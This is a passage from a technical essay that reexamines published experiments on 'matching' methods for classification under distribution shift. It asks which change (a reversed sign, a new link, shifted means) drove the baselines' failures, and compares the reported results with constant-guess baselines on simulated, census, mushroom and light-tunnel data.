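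The harder problem is deciding which covariates have shifted along with the label. The hospital's records on immune status and fever fit the true explanation, in which 12% of patients have sepsis and fever relates to sepsis as before. They fit a false explanation equally well, in which 20% have sepsis, immune status relates to sepsis as before, and fever now occurs in 32% of patients with sepsis and 16% of the others. Each explanation is a sparse joint shift with one shifted covariate.

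Chen and colleagues prove that only one explanation can fit if the covariates outside both candidate sets of shifted covariates are distributed differently enough across labels. With only immune status and fever, no covariates are left outside those sets, so the theorem doesn't help. A third covariate, such as a blood marker that depends only on sepsis, could show which explanation is correct.

Tasche also warns against choosing the shifted covariates by how well each explanation fits the test records. A good fit is weak evidence, because assuming covariate shift fits any unlabelled test data exactly, regardless of how the labels have changed.

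## Which change does the damage in the published experiments

The two papers that introduced matching for classification report experiments in which several things changed at once between training and test. Ordinary methods did badly in the test environments and matching usually did well, but the papers don't isolate the change that made ordinary methods fail. They describe their designs in enough detail to work out much of the answer.

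### The 2024 simulation

Goddard and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets. Each had two training environments and one test environment, with 1,000 cases per environment and three to seven covariates. One covariate was an effect of the label and the rest were its causes. They generated each dataset as follows:

1. Draw the causes from normal distributions with variance 1. Each cause's mean is a random number between −2 and 0 in the first training environment, between 0 and 2 in the second, and between 0 and 3 in the test environment.
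2. In every environment, draw a new coefficient between 0 and 1 for each cause, and scale the coefficients so that they sum to one.
3. Generate the training labels from a logistic model and the test labels from a probit, both without an intercept.
4. Generate the effect as a weighted sum of the causes plus standard normal noise. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the label but not on the environment.

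The experiment compared matching with a plain logistic regression on all the covariates and with invariant causal prediction. Only matching generalized to the test environment, as measured by both accuracy and squared error. Estimating the effect's test average with a straight line worked slightly better than with a smooth curve.

Goddard and colleagues attribute the failure of invariant causal prediction to interventions on all the label's causes. But if only the means had shifted, the causes would still have been an invariant set, so the redrawn coefficients are a more likely reason.

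### What the effect adds to the log-odds

The logistic regression had the wrong form even for the training data, because it treated the effect as one more covariate. Let z be the effect's value, and let a₁ and a₀ be its averages for labels 1 and 0 at the given values of the causes. The noise is standard normal, so comparing the two normal densities at z gives

log-odds = index + (a₁ − a₀) · (z − (a₁ + a₀)/2).

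Both averages are weighted sums of the causes, so the true log-odds contain products of the effect with each cause and products of the causes with each other. A plain logistic regression leaves these products out.

In a simple case with a single cause x, suppose the effect averages 0.8x for label 1 and 0.2x for label 0. A one-unit increase in the effect then raises the log-odds of label 1 by 0.6 at x = 1 and lowers them by 0.6 at x = −1. The two training environments lie mostly on opposite sides of zero, so a larger effect tends to favor label 1 in one environment and label 0 in the other. If the environments share their coefficients and their means mirror each other around zero, these opposite associations cancel exactly, and with enough data the pooled regression gives the effect a coefficient of zero.

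The regression then predicts from the causes alone. It does not use the information in the effect, but its probabilities given the causes are still correct in training. The missing product terms are therefore unlikely to explain a collapse in performance in the test environment.

### A reversed inequality

A better candidate is how the test labels are defined. In the paper's introductory example, the label is 1 when the index plus noise is above zero, but in the description of the simulation, the test label is 1 when this sum is *below* zero. If that description is correct, it reverses the sign of the whole index, so causes that made label 1 more likely in training make it less likely in the test environment. Goddard and colleagues don't discuss a reversal, and the inequality could be a misprint.

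In an example with two causes, the training weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the model predicts label 1 whenever the weighted sum of the causes is positive. Both causes have a mean of −1 in one training environment and +1 in the other, which are the midpoints of the ranges. For each change, the table gives the model's accuracy after that change alone and after combining it with all the changes in the rows above.

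| Change in the test environment | On its own | With the changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Both means move to 1.5 | 79% | 79% |
| A probit replaces the logistic model | 81% | 88% |
| The weights become 0.2 and 0.8 | 69% | 86% |
| Label 1 occurs below zero instead of above | 27% | 14% |

Without the reversal, the model does better in the test environment than in training because the higher means move most cases away from the decision boundary and the probit has less noise. Swapping the weights does little harm because the causes are mostly positive, so either weighted sum is usually positive. Even a model with the new weights would reach only 88%.

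If the inequality is a misprint, the logistic regression should typically have come within a few points of the best possible accuracy, which would be an odd result to report as a failure to generalize. This is some evidence that the simulation did reverse the sign, but not proof, because some of the 1,000 datasets will have had test means near zero or very different weights. The inequality appears in the revised preprint of July 2024, and Goddard and colleagues list no code on the preprint's page that would show whether it is a misprint.

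On the literal reading, the change from logistic to probit has almost nothing to do with the failure of logistic regression, and on its own it would have made that model more accurate. The paper presents this change as an example of what matching can handle.

### The 2026 simulation

In their later paper, Goddard and Xiang used a logistic model in every environment, and the ordinary methods failed anyway. In the version with two labels, there were one to five causes and one effect:

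| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each cause | 1 to 2 | −2 to −1 |
| Coefficient of each cause | 1 to 2 | −4 to 0 |
| Link | Logistic | Logistic |

The effect was again a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, with weights between −2 and 2 that depended on the label but not on the environment. The algorithm had to determine from the data which covariate was the effect.

Matching averaged about 95% accuracy, whether it used linear models or neural networks. An ordinary neural network averaged about 45%, and logistic regression also did poorly. Stabilized regression, which also relies on invariant sets, averaged about 50%. It rarely accepted any set, and without one it could do no better than chance.

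Here the sign reversal is explicit. The earlier example of a reversed coefficient and a shifted mean used the midpoints of these ranges, and nearly all of its error came from the sign reversal.

### How well a constant guess would do

The 95% looks less impressive when compared with a method that ignores the covariates and always predicts the most common training label. That method's performance depends on how the labels were generated, and the formula in the paper's simulation section is ambiguous about this. In the paper's introductory example, one label is the reference, with all its coefficients set to zero, so only the other label has coefficients to draw.

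If the simulation used this reference form with one cause, label 1 would have a probability of 0.90 for a typical training case and 0.95 for a typical test case, as in the earlier example. Label 1 would be the most common label in both environments because the coefficient and the covariate both change sign, and the two changes cancel in the index.

About 95% of training labels and 94% of test labels are label 1, averaged over the ranges in the table, the number of causes and the variation between cases. Always predicting label 1 would score about 94%, one point less than matching. It would score about 82% with one cause, 93% with two and 97% with three.

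The logistic regression does so badly because it uses the covariates. It has learned that lower covariate values make label 1 less likely, so it predicts the rare label for most test cases.

The formula can also be read as drawing both labels' coefficients from the same range. Only the difference between the two sets would then matter, and it is as likely to be positive as negative, so a constant guess would average 50% accuracy. But even someone who knew the true label probabilities given the causes would average only about 87%. Matching predicts from the causes, so it could hardly have reached 95%. Under the reference form, someone with the same knowledge would average about 95%, which agrees with the reported result.

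If the reference form is right, the two-label simulation shows that the reversal doesn't make matching fail. It gives little evidence about whether matching can identify the few cases with the other label, because a method with no means of identifying them would look almost as good.

The simulations with up to six labels are more convincing. Under the reference form, every label except the reference has coefficients from the same range, and these are redrawn for the test environment. With L labels, the most common training label therefore makes up at most 1/(L − 1) of test cases on average, or 50% with three labels and 20% with six.

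Matching also beat all the baselines in these simulations. Goddard and Xiang first ran it with as many effects as there were labels, one more than the theory requires. They then ran it with a single effect and assumed a multinomial logistic model for the test labels. It was less accurate with one effect but still beat them all.

### Census records

The experiments on real data test matching outside its assumptions, but they don't show which part of the distribution changed. Goddard and colleagues used records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from 14 variables, such as age, marital status and type of employment. They trained on people who had not graduated from college and tested on people who had.

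They divided the training data into environments in three different ways:

| Training data divided by | Matching, linear | Matching, smooth curve | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the US or not | 85.0% | 84.9% | 78.2% |
| Identifies as Caucasian or not | 85.0% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Regularly works over 40 hours a week or not | 68.4% | 59.1% | 77.0% |

Invariant causal prediction found no invariant predictors with any of the three divisions, so it made no predictions.

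The test group is college graduates in every row. Logistic regression pools the training data, so how that data is divided into environments hardly affects it. Matching loses 17 to 26 points when the data is divided by working hours, and Goddard and colleagues don't explain why. Dividing people by working hours is not obviously a bad choice, and an analyst with no test labels would have had three sets of predictions and no way to know that one was much worse.

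According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 76% of the people in these records earned $50,000 or less. If the test group resembled the whole population, guessing "$50,000 or less" for everyone would therefore do almost as well as the logistic regression. College graduates presumably earn more, so that guess would probably do worse among them, and matching's 85% is likely a real gain.

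It is less clear why matching should work here at all. Matching requires a variable that income affects in the same way for graduates and non-graduates, and the experiment doesn't establish that any of the 14 variables qualifies.

### Mushrooms

The largest differences between matching and logistic regression come from a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Goddard and colleagues trained on mushrooms from grassy and urban habitats and tested on those from meadows and paths. The last two columns of this table show the scores of constant guesses, calculated from the habitat counts in Schlimmer's *mushroom* dataset.

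| Test habitat | Matching, linear | Matching, smooth curve | Logistic regression | Always "edible" | Always "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadows | 76.0% | 87.5% | 46.2% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Paths | 88.1% | 90.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

On paths, 1,008 of the 1,144 mushrooms are poisonous. In meadows, 256 of 292 are edible. In the training habitats, 60% are edible.

Several of the models scored close to what a constant guess would have. On paths, logistic regression scored about what it would have by calling every mushroom edible, and linear matching scored exactly what it would have by calling every mushroom poisonous. With a smooth curve, matching beat the better constant guess by 2.8 points on paths and fell 0.2 points short of it in meadows. Equal scores don't prove that the models made constant predictions, but matching's 76-point lead over logistic regression on paths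 could come entirely from predicting the majority label.

That result still has some value, because the smooth version did well in both test habitats without seeing any test labels, even though most mushrooms are edible in one and poisonous in the other. Always predicting the most common training label would have scored 87.7% in meadows and 11.9% on paths.

The data are also an odd test of a changed label mechanism. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) describes the 8,124 records as hypothetical samples based on a field guide's descriptions of 23 species. The guide classifies each species as a whole, and the dataset counts species of unknown edibility as poisonous. The hidden cause that shifts between habitats is therefore probably the mix of species, while the rule that makes a given species poisonous is the same everywhere.

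Smell alone is also close to being an invariant set. In Schlimmer's counts, every mushroom that smells of almond or anise is edible, and every mushroom with any other smell is poisonous. Of the 3,528 with no smell, only 120 are poisonous. A rule that calls a mushroom edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing is therefore wrong for only those 120 of the 8,124 mushrooms. Even if all 120 grew on paths, the rule would be right for 89.5% of the mushrooms there. In meadows it would be right for at least 87.7%, because only 36 mushrooms there are poisonous.

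This rule comes from the whole dataset, and an analyst with only grassy and urban mushrooms might not have learned all of it. Goddard and colleagues may not have been able to use it either. The repository lists 22 features, but they mention 16, which they describe as relating to size, shape and colour. If they left out smell, an approach based on invariant sets could not have used the covariate that would have helped it most.

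### The light tunnel

Goddard and Xiang also tested matching on a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from an LED passes through two polarizing filters to sensors. The label was the brightness of the LED's green component, grouped into three levels. The covariates included sensor readings, the filter angles and the current drawn by the LED.

The green setting varied within a low range in one environment, a medium range in another and a high range in the third. Goddard and Xiang trained on two environments and tested on the remaining one, using each as the test environment in turn. They repeated each analysis 1,000 times on random subsamples of 750 cases.

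Matching with neural networks was the most accurate method in all three test environments. An ordinary neural network and logistic regression averaged at most about 50% accuracy when the test range was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium. The best-scoring choices of effects and inputs often agreed with the device's known causal structure, a check that isn't possible with census data.

None of the covariates cause the green setting, so the label mechanism changed only in how often each setting occurred. The sensors responded to light as before, with no link changed and no sign reversed. This is close to label shift, for which older corrections exist, but each level groups many settings, and their mix within a level can differ between environments. Goddard and Xiang didn't include a label-shift correction among their baselines, so the experiment doesn't show how much matching adds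 to one.

### A design that would separate the causes

To find out which change does the damage, a simulation would have to vary the changes independently. Three factors with three settings each would cover most of the questions:

| Factor | Settings in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Means of the causes | As in training; further from the decision boundary; on the other side of it |
| Link | Logistic; probit with the same coefficients; probit with the index divided by 1.702 |
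| Coefficients | As in training; redrawn with the same signs; reversed |

This gives 27 combinations. Changing one factor at a time would take fewer but would miss interactions. In the two-label simulation of 2026, for example, reversing only the coefficients would have made label 1 rare, and the constant guess would have failed. The guess did well only because the means changed sign too.

Each combination also needs a few reference points that the published experiments lack. The constant guess gives a floor, and the true test probabilities given the causes give a ceiling. A logistic regression that includes the missing product terms would show how much of the plain regression's error comes from omitting them. The study should report log loss as well as accuracy, because accuracy can hide the harm from a new link.

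A fourth factor, whether the effect depends on the label and the causes in the same way in every environment, matters for matching itself. Both simulations held this dependence fixed, so the main assumption behind matching was always true. Du and Xiang relaxed this assumption in their linear simulations, but neither classification paper does. The calculations above suggest that plain regression would lose most in the combinations with reversed coefficients. Matching should lose most where the effect's dependence changes. A simulation that gradually varied both the coefficients and this dependence could show how large a change in the latter makes plain regression the better choice.
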